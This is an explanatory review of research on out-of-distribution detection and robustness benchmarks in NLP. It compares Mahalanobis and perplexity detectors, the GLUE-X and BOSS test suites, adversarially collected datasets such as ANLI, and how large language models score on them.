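The matrix Σ records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. With a single number, the formula gives the square of how many standard deviations it is from the average. If the average is 10, a text with a value of 16 has a distance of 9 when the standard deviation is 2, but only 1 when it is 6.

Zhou and colleagues also changed the training to make these distances more informative. Alongside the usual training for sentiment, they added a contrastive penalty for each pair of reviews i and j:

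- same label: ‖h_i − h_j‖²
- different labels: max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_j‖²)

Here ξ is the largest squared distance between any two reviews with the same label in the current batch. Training pulls reviews with the same label into a tight cluster and moves the two clusters apart. It uses no foreign text. The clusters are meant to be tight enough that foreign text falls outside both.

The method worked almost perfectly in their experiments. The table shows AUROC and miss rate for detectors built on SST-2, averaged over six foreign datasets. It includes their results, which used RoBERTa Large, and later RoBERTa Base results from *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) for comparison.

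| Detector | Zhou and colleagues | Chen and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.9 / 61.3 | 88.1 / 70.0 |
| Mahalanobis, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.9 / 18.3 | 91.9 / 48.8 |
| Mahalanobis, contrastive training | 99.9 / 0.6 | 95.4 / 29.4 |
| Mahalanobis, average over all layers and words | – | 97.8 / 10.7 |

The contrastive training barely changed sentiment accuracy, which was 96.3% with it and 96.4% without. But in the rerun, the contrastively trained classifier missed 29.4% of foreign texts instead of 0.6%.

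The smaller model does not explain this gap. Zhou and colleagues also tried RoBERTa Base and reported a mean miss rate of 2.0% across four training datasets, including SST-2, so the rate for SST-2 was at most 8% even if the other three were zero. The choice of foreign text doesn't explain the gap either. The two studies share five of their six foreign datasets, and the sixth is MNLI in one and SNLI in the other. If the original detector had missed every SNLI pair, its mean miss rate would still be about 17%.

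The amount of training data is a more likely cause. Zhou and colleagues used a version of SST-2 with 67,349 examples, which includes phrases as well as sentences. Chen and colleagues list 6,920 training sentences in their 2023 paper, which reports the same miss rates for these methods. Zhou and colleagues also trained for ten passes through the data, compared with five in the 2023 paper.

So the benchmark is nearly saturated on one set of figures but far from saturated on the other. A new method that reaches 99% AUROC on SST-2 has little room to improve on Zhou and colleagues' result, but it may still be an advance for classifiers with less training data.

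### Detection without fine-tuning

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to pretrained RoBERTa Base without fine-tuning it. They used 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data and the other datasets as foreign text. The detector had a miss rate of zero on SST-2, MNLI, RTE and Multi30K. After ordinary fine-tuning on 20 Newsgroups, the same detector missed 28.5% of the RTE texts and 17.5% of the Multi30K captions.

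Their explanation is that a pretrained model groups texts by source, with newsgroup posts in one cluster and captions in another. Fine-tuning splits the newsgroup cluster into smaller clusters by topic, and foreign texts often end up in the gaps between them.

The same kind of detector does much worse when SST-2 is the familiar data. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that it missed 35.8% of foreign texts on average with SST-2, compared with 0.01% with 20 Newsgroups. The 20 Newsgroups figure agrees with the near-perfect result from Uppaal and colleagues. The choice of familiar dataset can therefore matter more than the choice of detection method.

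A pretrained model also cannot classify sentiment without fine-tuning. Uppaal and colleagues measured its accuracy on IMDb at 50%, the same as guessing. A company could use a pretrained model for detection and a fine-tuned one for classification, or stop fine-tuning early. Going from one pass through the IMDb training data to ten raised accuracy only from 93.8% to 93.9%, but increased the share of SST-2 sentences the detector missed from 25.4% to 61.8%.

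### Whether an IMDb review is foreign to SST-2

That last comparison treats SST-2 sentences as foreign to an IMDb classifier, although both datasets contain film reviews with the same two labels. Researchers disagree about whether it should. Zhou and colleagues define a text as foreign only if none of the classifier's labels fits it, so they do not count the two datasets as foreign to each other. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also focuses on texts that need a new label. Uppaal and colleagues count the pair as a test of detection, as do Chen and colleagues in both of their papers.

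The distinction between semantic and background shift accounts for the disagreement. Write s for the semantic features of a text x and b for its background features. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* treats b as independent of the label y, and it follows that

p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) · p(y)

Because the background features have dropped out, an ideal classifier would be equally confident about a critic's sentence and a viewer's full-length review if their opinions were equally clear. When a language model estimates the probability of the whole text, p(x) = p(s) · p(b), the result also depends on the background features.

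Arora and colleagues tested this prediction by comparing maximum softmax with a detector based on perplexity. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on the familiar texts, then used it to score each new text of T words:

score(x) = exp[(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | earlier words)]

This score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that GPT-2 gives to each word based on the words before it. A low score suggests unfamiliar text. The table shows AUROC for both detectors.

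| Familiar → new text | Type of shift | Maximum softmax | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 news topics → 36 others | Semantic | 78.9 | 60.2 |
| 4 Wikipedia categories → 10 others | Semantic | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | Background | 66.2 | 97.9 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | Background | 57.5 | 98.7 |
| SNLI → RTE | Background | 78.7 | 94.6 |
| MNLI → RTE | Background | 76.5 | 68.0 |

The prediction holds in every row except the last. Perplexity's advantage may be smaller than it looks, since Chen and colleagues got an AUROC of only 79.7 with it on SST-2 and IMDb in 2023. They also compared more detectors on eight shifts. Four were background shifts, between review collections or between tweets and Wikipedia comments, and four were semantic shifts, in which new topics or requests appeared. The table shows the detectors' average miss rates.

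| Detector | Background shifts | Semantic shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.9 | 56.9 |
| Perplexity | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned RoBERTa | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| Mahalanobis, pretrained RoBERTa | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Both Mahalanobis distances combined | 36.9 | 36.1 |

Fine-tuning makes the Mahalanobis detector better at detecting semantic shifts but worse at detecting background shifts. GNOME combines the detectors with and without fine-tuning by putting their distances on the same scale and averaging them. It is nearly as good as the better of the two on each type of shift. When SST-2 classifiers were given text from other tasks, which involves both types of shift, GNOME missed 26.0% of that text.

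A high score on background shifts is not always desirable. The pretrained Mahalanobis detector flagged 99.99% of IMDb reviews as foreign to SST-2. But a RoBERTa trained on SST-2 classifies about 92% of IMDb reviews correctly, so a system with this detector would refuse thousands of reviews it could have classified correctly. Maximum softmax accepted 90.5% of them. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but it would be the better behaviour in most products. Chen and colleagues defend the stricter approach for safety-critical uses, where one wrong answer may do more harm than many refusals. Arora and colleagues suggest that when a shift mainly affects the background, adapting the classifier may be more useful than detecting the new text.

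Maximum softmax gives little warning on tests built to exploit shortcuts, where classifiers fail and detection would be most valuable. In Arora and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was 55.0 for MNLI classifiers on HANS, because a model that relies on word overlap assigns high confidence when the overlap is complete. Perplexity reached 98.3, since HANS's template sentences are unusual. On crowdworkers' rewrites of IMDb reviews, maximum softmax scored 63.7 and perplexity 53.5, so neither reliably distinguished edited reviews from ordinary ones.

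Perplexity has its own weakness with repetitive text. In one test, adding "and true is true" five times to each MNLI premise reduced perplexity's AUROC to 19.6. Repeated phrases are easy for language models to predict, so the altered text looked more normal than the original.

### Length as a shortcut for detectors

A detector might separate newsgroup posts from SST-2 sentences just by counting words, since the posts are about fifteen times as long. This would work much less well for SNLI and WMT16, whose examples average 21 and 22 words, compared with 19 for SST-2.

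Length does not seem to explain the 2020 results. Longer texts hurt the bag-of-words model, because it adds up evidence from every word and so tends to reach a more extreme total. BERT Base had its lowest AUROC on 20 Newsgroups, where a word count would have worked best.

Length is a more serious concern for the newer detectors. Arora and colleagues tried scoring texts by their total log probability, which tends to be lower for longer texts because it is a sum over words. With IMDb as the familiar data, the AUROC on SST-2 was near zero, meaning the score ranked almost every pair of familiar and foreign texts in the wrong order. Reversing the score would give a nearly perfect detector that does little more than measure length. To avoid this problem, they divided the total by the number of words.

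Distance-based detectors may also respond to text length. In 2023, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 and tested how well a simple classifier could recover a sentence's length from the model's internal representation. As fine-tuning went on, the classifier became less accurate and the detector became worse at recognising IMDb reviews as foreign.

Results from their 2022 method also suggest that sentence length helps detection. The method averages RoBERTa's representations over every word and layer instead of using one summary from the last layer. This raised the accuracy of recovering sentence length from 49% to 91%, and in an early experiment it raised AUROC on 20 Newsgroups from 90.5 to 99.99. But the new representation also held more information about grammar and word order, so the AUROC gain may not come from length alone.

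Length cannot be the whole explanation. With 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data, Uppaal and colleagues' pretrained detector missed only 1.2% of IMDb reviews. The reviews average 230 words and the newsgroup posts 289, so a word count would not separate them well. Cutting every text to the same number of words would test more directly how much the detectors depend on length.

### How realistic the foreign text is

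Arora and colleagues left this kind of test out of their study because people usually know what a classifier is for and rarely send it text meant for another task. Few users would submit an image caption to a film-review classifier, for example. A program that collects reviews from websites could still pick up advertisements, plot summaries or comments about something else, but many of these would resemble film reviews more closely than newsgroup posts about motorcycles do.

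Detectors do much worse when the foreign text comes from a familiar source. Zhou and colleagues held back one topic of 20 Newsgroups during training, then tested whether their detector could recognise it. The best AUROC was 78.5, compared with 98.9 for text from other datasets. Uppaal and colleagues similarly divided a set of news articles by topic. The pretrained Mahalanobis detector scored 55.0, close to chance, and a fine-tuned version scored 87.7.

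SST-2 has only two labels, so researchers cannot hold one out and still train a sentiment classifier. But the dataset already excludes a third class, neutral sentences. A sentence such as "The film is set in Lisbon" matches SST-2's reviews in subject and style but fits neither label, so it is a semantic shift with almost no background shift. The 389 neutral sentences in Socher and colleagues' test set would therefore be a harder and more realistic test than image captions.

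They could also help interpret the existing scores. Most image captions express no opinion, so a classifier may be unsure about them because they are neutral rather than because they are foreign. If its confidence is equally low on neutral sentences about films, the 2020 test mainly measures whether a classifier notices the absence of sentiment. A confident answer may even be correct for some foreign texts. A newsgroup post can praise a motorcycle, and readers might rate a caption about laughing children as positive. Zhou and colleagues inspected samples by hand to check that the foreign texts did not fit the familiar labels, but a few exceptions could greatly affect FAR95, which depends on the 5% of foreign texts that are hardest to catch.

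## GLUE-X and BOSS: suites that select harder shifts

Results are hard to compare across papers when each team chooses its own test data. A suite fixes the training and test sets for several tasks. GLUE-X (2022, revised in 2023) pairs each task with well-known datasets from other sources, while BOSS (2023) selects datasets on which a trained model does badly. Performance drops much more on BOSS, but the drops are harder to interpret.

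### GLUE-X

Yang and colleagues kept the training sets of eight GLUE tasks and added 15 out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets, a few of which are used for two tasks. They tested 21 models, including two GPT models that they prompted instead of fine-tuning. ELECTRA-large, a Transformer pretrained to detect replaced words in text, performed best. The table shows its scores and those of human annotators.

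| Training set | What the model decides | OOD test sets | ELECTRA, ID | ELECTRA, OOD | People, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart | 97.3 | 94.7 | 92.4 |
| MNLI | NLI, three labels | MNLI mismatched, SNLI, SICK | 89.3 | 76.9 | 84.1 |
| RTE | NLI, two labels | HANS, SciTail | 88.5 | 78.7 | 86.5 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | NewsQA, converted | 93.7 | 80.4 | 81.1 |
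| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | QQP, tweets | 92.6 | 70.0 | 79.3 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | MRPC, tweets | 89.8 | 77.2 | 78.5 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | SICK | 88.1 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | School English exams | 74.3 | 37.9 | 59.0 |
| Average | | | 89.18 | 74.62 | 80.14 |

The fine-tuned models lost 20% of their in-distribution score on average, and ELECTRA-large lost 16%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's architecture affects robustness more than its size does. The smallest T5, with 61 million parameters, lost 18.6%, while BERT Large, with more than five times as many, lost 21.0%. But the three sizes of ELECTRA lost between 16.3% and 21.1%, so size can matter just as much.

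### How people scored on GLUE-X

A crowdsourcing company recruited annotators who had a degree in English or a doctorate from an English-speaking country. To put them in a similar position to the models, the researchers gave them brief instructions and a few examples from the training dataset, then had them label 1,000 examples from each OOD test set. Two people labelled each example, except in SICK, where ten did.

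The human average is 80.1 in the published paper and 81.3 in the introduction to Yang and colleagues' revised preprint, although both versions list 80.14 in their main results. The published paper's appendix has different human scores for RTE, MRPC and QQP, which raise the average to 81.3. According to a footnote, the researchers were still adjusting the scores for these three tasks. The two human scores for QQP are 78.5 and 85.4, so ELECTRA-large is either 1 point or 8 points behind people on that task.

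People also do worse on the new data. Yang and colleagues report a human average of 87.1 on the original GLUE tasks, 7 points higher than on the OOD data, while ELECTRA-large lost 14.6 points. Nearly half of the model's drop could therefore come from harder examples or unfamiliar labelling conventions. This estimate is rough because the 87.1 matches the human baseline on GLUE's public leaderboard, so the two human scores probably came from different people. Miller and colleagues' human baseline for SQuAD is more reliable because the same people answered questions from every test set.

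### What the GLUE-X average hides

CoLA and MRPC account for half of ELECTRA-large's total drop across the eight tasks, and CoLA alone accounts for nearly a third. CoLA also uses a different scale, Matthews correlation, on which guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100, while guessing on a balanced two-label test gives an accuracy of 50. Without CoLA, the gap between the model and people shrinks from 5.5 points to 3.3.

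The CoLA shift may also change what counts as a correct answer. Yang and colleagues converted multiple-choice questions from high-school English exams, labelling sentences with the right option "acceptable" and sentences with a wrong option "unacceptable". One acceptable example introduces a young man as a company's CEO and then adds "In other words, he is in charge of the company." If a wrong option had been "On the contrary", the sentence would make no sense but would still be grammatical, and a model that had learned to judge grammar would lose points for correctly accepting it. People scored 59.0 on this test, far below their scores on the other seven.

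Averaging within a task can also hide large differences. The T5-large model in GLUE-X averages 76.4 on the three test sets for MNLI. If it scores about the same on MNLI's mismatched genres as on the matched ones (88.8), and scores 87.3 on SNLI, as a T5-large did in BOSS, then its score on SICK must be about 53. Most of the apparent fragility of MNLI-trained models would then come from SICK, whose labelling conventions differ from MNLI's.

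Good scores also don't show that a model uses the right evidence. Yang and colleagues compared the words that most influenced each model with the words people marked as reasons for their answers. RoBERTa-large had the third-best OOD average but agreed least with people on sentiment, with an F1 of 11.5. On SNLI its agreement was second highest, at 34.9, so the measure depends heavily on the dataset.

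### How BOSS selects its datasets

Yuan and colleagues object that GLUE-X chooses its datasets mainly by popularity. BOSS covers five tasks: sentiment, toxic comments, NLI, extractive reading comprehension and named entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Each task has one training dataset and three OOD test sets. The project's code page, *ood nlp* (2023), gives three rules for selecting them:

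1. The training dataset should teach the model enough to handle the task. In practice this means that it is large and varied.
2. The datasets for a task should come from different distributions. The researchers avoid using two datasets from one source and compare texts with the similarity measure they applied to SST-2 and IMDb.
3. The shifts should be challenging. The researchers train a model on the ID dataset, test it on the remaining candidates and prefer those that cause the largest drops.

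BOSS uses MNLI as its NLI training dataset because it is large and covers more kinds of text than SNLI. The table shows what happened to the other seven candidates. The accuracies are for a T5-large model trained on MNLI, which scored 89.40 on MNLI itself.

| Candidate | Source of the text | Similarity to MNLI | Accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | Pairs generated by a language model | 85.23 | 63.32 | Selected |
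| CB | News, conversation and other English texts | 68.11 | 63.40 | Rejected as too similar |
| SNLI | Image captions | 47.42 | 87.32 | Rejected as too similar |
| DocNLI | News and Wikipedia documents | 34.91 | 75.67 | Rejected for its small drop |
| ANLI | Pairs written to fool a model | 16.27 | 36.19 | Selected |
| ContractNLI | Legal contracts | 3.62 | 37.06 | Selected |
| BioNLI | Biomedical abstracts | 2.28 | 77.63 | Rejected for its small drop |

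The second and third rules conflict here. Yuan and colleagues excluded BioNLI, the least similar dataset, because the model performs well enough on it, but included WANLI, the most similar. They made an exception for WANLI because it was built from MNLI, so some similarity is expected.

Yuan and colleagues made the same exception in reading comprehension. A T5 trained on SQuAD scored 93.14 on SQuAD itself, 51.19 on AdversarialQA, 63.77 on NewsQA and 37.47 on SearchQA, and the last three became the OOD test sets. AdversarialQA's passages have a similarity of 96.29 to SQuAD's, the highest of any candidate. Miller and colleagues' new SQuAD test sets have the lowest similarity, 42.83, but Yuan and colleagues rejected them because the model still scored 89.02 on them.

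The low score on ContractNLI could have causes other than a failure of inference. ContractNLI's premises are whole contracts that average about 1,700 words, compared with 19 words in MNLI, and its label frequencies also differ. A larger T5 with no training on the task scored 35.44 on MNLI, which matches the share of MNLI's most common label, so it probably gave the same answer every time. The same model scored 46.29 on ContractNLI. The MNLI-trained model's 37.06 on ContractNLI is therefore lower than a model can score by repeating one label.

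### Writing examples that a model gets wrong

ANLI (Adversarial NLI) was built by adversarial collection, in which people write test examples and researchers keep those that a particular model gets wrong. Yixin Nie and colleagues released it in 2020. They collected it as follows:

1. A worker receives a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and writes a hypothesis to fit.
2. A trained model labels the pair.
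3. If the model gives the target label, the worker tries another hypothesis. If it gives a different label, other workers check whether the target label is correct.
4. Pairs that fooled the model and passed the check can enter the test set.
5. The researchers train a stronger model, partly on the new pairs, and repeat the process against it.

ANLI has three rounds of data collection, the first against BERT and the other two against RoBERTa. BOSS combines the rounds into a test set of 3,200 pairs.

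The check in the third step is essential because selecting pairs that the model seems to get wrong also selects pairs that the writers mislabeled. Suppose writers mislabel 5 of every 100 pairs, and the model labels 90% of the other 95 correctly. The model will disagree with the writers on about 9.5 of the correctly labeled pairs and up to 5 of the mislabeled ones, so up to about a third of the selected pairs will be mislabeled. If the checkers catch nine in ten of these, the share falls back to about 5%. Pairs with a debatable label are harder to remove because the checkers may interpret them as the writer did.

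Adversarial collection also changes the meaning of a low score. The model that the workers were trying to fool would score zero on the selected pairs, while random guessing would score about 33%. Suppose a new model repeats the old model's mistakes on a share s of the pairs and has an accuracy of c on the rest:

accuracy = (1 − s) · c

If s is 50% and c is 72%, accuracy is 36%, almost exactly T5-large's score on ANLI. A score near 33% could therefore come from a model that guesses or from a fairly competent one that shares many of the old model's weaknesses.

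DynaSent applies the idea to sentiment in two rounds. In the first, crowdworkers labeled Yelp sentences chosen because a model was likely to misjudge them. In the second, crowdworkers wrote sentences to fool a stronger model, often by editing an existing sentence. DynaSent's Yelp sentences help explain why DynaSent and Yelp are the most similar pair of sentiment datasets that Yuan and colleagues compared.

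For AdversarialQA, workers read SQuAD passages and wrote questions that a reading model answered wrongly. They wrote separate sets of questions against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and BOSS combines the three. Because the passages come from SQuAD, the drop from 93.14 to 51.19 comes mainly from the questions rather than unfamiliar text.

WANLI starts from a model's uncertainty instead of its errors, using MNLI pairs on which the model's predictions kept changing during training. GPT-3 wrote new pairs with similar patterns, and crowdworkers revised and labelled them. Predictions may keep changing because a pair requires careful reasoning or because people would disagree about its label, so this method can also favour ambiguous examples.

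### Five methods for improving robustness

Yuan and colleagues used BOSS to test five training methods. The last column of the table is the mean over the six OOD test sets for sentiment and NLI, calculated from the scores in their paper.

| Training method | What it changes | MNLI | ANLI | Mean of six OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 89.40 | 36.19 | 51.5 |
| FreeLB | Adds small disturbances to the word vectors | 89.83 | 36.13 | 52.2 |
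| Focal loss | Gives more weight to examples the model finds hard | 89.17 | 36.53 | 52.0 |
| Label smoothing | Discourages complete certainty | 89.68 | 36.50 | 51.4 |
| EDA | Adds copies with words swapped, deleted or replaced | 65.57 | 34.50 | 49.6 |
| Ensemble | Trains the model alongside one that captures known shortcuts | 77.67 | 35.16 | 38.5 |

The best method, FreeLB, improved the mean by only 0.7 points. In reading comprehension, it raised T5's score by 1.3 points on NewsQA and 2.1 on SearchQA but lowered it by 0.1 on AdversarialQA. Yuan and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning remains a strong baseline.

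A few larger gains are misleading. EDA raised accuracy on ContractNLI from 37.06 to 46.25, but always predicting the same label would score 46.29, and the same training lowered the model's MNLI score by nearly 24 points. The ensemble's poor results may also depend on its setup, since a similar method by Ravuru and Srivastava clearly improved BERT on HANS.

### Three relationships between ID and OOD scores

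Yuan and colleagues also asked whether improving a model's ID score improves its OOD score. They varied model size, training time, the number of training examples and the share of trainable weights, then plotted each model's two scores against each other. They describe three shapes in these plots.

| Shape | Where they found it | What happens to the OOD score as the ID score rises |
|---|---|---|
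| Straight line | Sentiment, named entities, two of three toxicity tests | It rises steadily |
| Bent line | Reading comprehension | It rises slowly, then quickly |
| V | NLI | It falls, then rises |

The remaining toxicity test, AdvCivil, contains comments altered with typos and distracting sentences. There, models with higher ID scores did worse.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the reading comprehension curve bends because models learn shortcuts first and the task itself later. But plotting scores on a linear scale could produce a similar curve even if what the models learn doesn't change. Miller and colleagues' SQuAD results fit a straight line better on a probit scale. Suppose SearchQA scores follow such a line with a slope of 1, passing through the T5 model's scores of 93.14 on SQuAD and 37.47 on SearchQA. A model scoring 50 on SQuAD would then score about 4 on SearchQA, and one scoring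 80 would score about 17. Each extra SQuAD point would add an average of about 0.4 points on SearchQA between 50 and 80, but about 1.6 between 80 and 93.

To explain the V in NLI, Yuan and colleagues propose that mid-performing models learn a distracting task, such as detecting word overlap, which better models learn to ignore. The evidence from ANLI is weak because the plotted scores run only from about 28% to 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. With 3,200 test pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard error of 0.8 points, so it would usually fall between 31.7% and 35.0%. Scores near 28% are too low for guessing, but they could come from models that had learned the same shortcuts as the models ANLI's examples were written to fool, which would fit the proposed explanation.

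The exact shape is less certain. Yuan and colleagues removed outliers by hand to make the fitted lines clearer, and many points come from successive stages of the same training run, so they are not independent. A V also fits data more easily than a straight line because its turning point can move.

ContractNLI's V covers a wider range, from about 10% to 45%, but all of it lies below the score a model would get by always predicting the most common label. A model could produce part of this V just by changing which label it predicts most often. WANLI gives better support, since models reach above 60% on it.

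### The dispute over choosing tests by the size of the drop

Choosing test sets because a model fails on them makes a benchmark's average performance drop larger. T5-large scores an average of 26 points lower on the seven NLI candidates than on MNLI. The average drop is 44 points for the three datasets that BOSS selected, but only 9 for the three with the highest scores. Because the model is the same in each case, the size of the average drop depends mostly on which datasets the researchers kept.

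In *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Samuel Bowman and George Dahl argue more broadly that adversarial, out-of-distribution test sets guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities a benchmark should measure. Choosing examples that one model gets wrong can also leave out parts of the task that this model already handles well.

A large drop on a BOSS dataset can come from the shift, but also from hard or ambiguous examples, different label frequencies or a weakness specific to T5, the model used for selection. T5 scores 29 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD. Difficulty could account for about a third of that drop, since people also score about 10 points lower on NewsQA, as Miller and colleagues note.

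Yuan and colleagues reply that easy shifts cannot measure progress. The GLUE-X sentiment results support this: 11 of the 19 fine-tuned models average between 91 and 94 on the OOD sets, and ELECTRA-large beats the human annotators. A harder test can reveal differences that an easy one misses. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 with 3 billion parameters on MNLI, it scored only 1.2 points higher than T5-large on MNLI but 9.8 points higher on ANLI. *Robustness in Large Language Models* still recommends BOSS in 2025 as a more challenging test of generalization.

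But a very hard test, like a very easy one, can fail to separate methods. The five robustness methods and ordinary fine-tuning all scored between 34.5 and 36.5 on ANLI. With 3,200 pairs, that range is too narrow to rank most of them. A hard test also isn't necessarily valid, since a dataset with random labels would be hard for every model.

Researchers could keep the harder datasets and still separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test. They could collect human scores on each test set, as GLUE-X did, or measure target drops, which requires training data from the new source. ANLI, WANLI, AdversarialQA, NewsQA and SearchQA all have training sets of at least 30,000 examples.

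## The same datasets used on large language models

A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SST-2 learned sentiment analysis from a known set of film reviews, so anyone can check that tweets come from a different source. Large language models have no comparable training set. Developers pretrain them on much of the public web, usually train them further to follow instructions, and often keep the data secret. Users then describe the task in a prompt. The training data may include the entire IMDb dataset with its labels, or none of it.

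### What counts as out-of-distribution

*Robustness in Large Language Models* still defines OOD generalization relative to the training distribution. For a prompted model, that distribution could mean several things.

| Reference point | What would be out-of-distribution | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Kinds of text that are rare or absent in pretraining | The data are vast and often secret |
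| Instruction tuning | Tasks or answer formats missing from the tuning examples | The tuning data may include these very datasets, rewritten as questions and answers |
| Examples in the prompt | Text from a different source than the examples | Many prompts contain no examples |
| Release date | Text published after the training data were collected | New text can closely resemble old text |

A test set can be in-distribution relative to a model's instruction tuning but out-of-distribution relative to its prompt. This is true of SNLI if the tuning included SNLI and the prompt gives examples from MNLI. Yuan and colleagues consider a shift over time the only one that researchers can be sure of. If a test was released after a model was trained, the model can't have seen the test itself, but it may have seen very similar text. A restaurant review from this year, for example, may differ very little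 from one written in 2019.

Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, assume that product reviews from the shopping site Flipkart and a set of medical diagnosis cases are out-of-distribution for Llama 2 and Mixtral. GLUE-X also uses Flipkart reviews as shifted data, but for models trained on SST-2, where readers can verify that the data is shifted. Kannangara and Dutta define out-of-distribution data as data whose distribution differs from those in every stage of training, but their experiments use only the last stage as the reference point.

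Another solution is to control all of the model's training data. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors. Misspelled words are therefore new to the model, and the researchers can set the size of the shift by choosing how many words to misspell. They measured its effect with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. When every word contained an error, the model activated nearly 30% more features than on clean text.

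They also added typing errors to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. With errors in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. Web text is full of typing errors, so these models must have seen many of them in pretraining. Evidently, even a familiar kind of change can lower a model's score, so a drop alone does not prove that the test is out-of-distribution.

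Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, point out that averaging scores across a benchmark's questions means treating them as a random sample of some real use. But a program that uses NLI to check contracts would process different sentences from one that checks news summaries. They found that changing the weights of questions in four benchmarks, including ANLI, changed scores by up to 10% and models' rankings by up to five places.

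### gpt-3.5-turbo on BOSS in 2023

Yuan and colleagues also ran several large language models on BOSS. The table compares their fine-tuned T5 with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of that period. For the last two columns, they put a few examples in the prompt, either from the dataset used to fine-tune T5 or from the same source as the test set. Scores are F1 for reading comprehension and accuracy for the other tasks.

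| Test set | Fine-tuned T5 | gpt-3.5-turbo, no examples | Examples from T5's training dataset | Examples from the test's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (T5's training dataset) | 90.94 | 85.63 | 87.75 | – |
| DynaSent | 47.38 | 74.46 | 77.18 | 79.10 |
| SemEval | 49.90 | 68.33 | 65.26 | 66.79 |
| SST | 75.16 | 77.04 | 75.07 | 74.95 |
| MNLI (T5's training dataset) | 89.40 | 68.78 | 68.12 | – |
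| ANLI | 36.19 | 46.84 | 49.47 | 49.72 |
| ContractNLI | 37.06 | 50.82 | 49.59 | – |
| WANLI | 63.32 | 48.95 | 49.47 | 49.46 |
| SQuAD (T5's training dataset) | 93.14 | 81.21 | 82.82 | – |
| AdversarialQA | 51.19 | 50.49 | 50.78 | 54.29 |
| NewsQA | 63.77 | 47.68 | 50.37 | 56.63 |
| SearchQA | 37.47 | 64.38 | 64.10 | – |

Without examples, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 27 points higher than T5 on DynaSent and 12 points lower on SQuAD. T5 scored higher on all three datasets it was trained on, and gpt-3.5-turbo scored higher on six of the nine others. Yuan and colleagues concluded that a fine-tuned model is the better choice for in-distribution data and a prompted one for out-of-distribution data.

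This helps in choosing a model, but it does not compare robustness in the earlier sense. From Amazon to DynaSent, T5's score falls by 43.6 points and gpt-3.5-turbo's by 11.2. T5's fall is a source drop, but gpt-3.5-turbo's is only a difference between its scores on two tests, because nobody in this experiment trained it on Amazon reviews. As Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, gpt-3.5-turbo may also have seen any of these datasets in pretraining.

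The choice of tests also favours gpt-3.5-turbo. Yuan and colleagues preferred datasets on which a fine-tuned T5 did badly, so a model with different weaknesses would probably look better on them. SQuAD itself favours T5, because thousands of training examples had taught it where SQuAD's crowdworkers start and end an answer, while gpt-3.5-turbo had to guess.

The last two columns approximate a target drop, with prompt examples in place of training data. On the five sentiment and NLI tests that have both scores, examples from the test's own source changed accuracy by between −0.1 and 1.9 points compared with examples from T5's training dataset, so the prompt examples hardly acted as a training distribution. In reading comprehension, examples from the test's own source added 3.5 points on AdversarialQA and 6.3 on NewsQA. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such examples convey the length of the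 texts or the style of the questions.

Examples can also do harm. LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from Meta, scored 68.2 on ContractNLI without examples and 19.3 with examples from MNLI.

### Five NLI tests in *Lost in Inference*

NLI was once a standard way to compare language models, but developers of large models mostly stopped using it. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3's release paper was the only major one to report an NLI score, which was a low score on part of ANLI. They wanted to know whether the tests were no longer useful or had just gone out of fashion.

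They tested six base models (pretrained models without instruction tuning) on SNLI, MNLI, HANS, ANLI and αNLI. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three sizes of Mistral's models. An αNLI question gives two observations and asks which of two hypotheses better explains them. For example, if Ana cycled to work and walked home, it is more likely that her bicycle was stolen than that it was repainted. Each prompt listed the possible answers with letters, and the researchers took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer.

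Without examples in the prompt, every model did poorly on every dataset except αNLI. A single example raised accuracy sharply. Examples beyond three or four added little, and accuracy stopped improving at around ten. One example can hardly teach a model what entailment is, so it probably clarifies the task and the form of the answer. Scores without examples may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the model's ability to make inferences.

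When given examples, the best models reached 80% to 90% on some of the tests. None exceeded 70% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool BERT and RoBERTa, although the larger models did far better than a fine-tuned BERT. Madaan and colleagues used the third and hardest round of ANLI. They tested base models from 2024 that answered with one letter and no written reasoning, so the result does not show how high later models can score.

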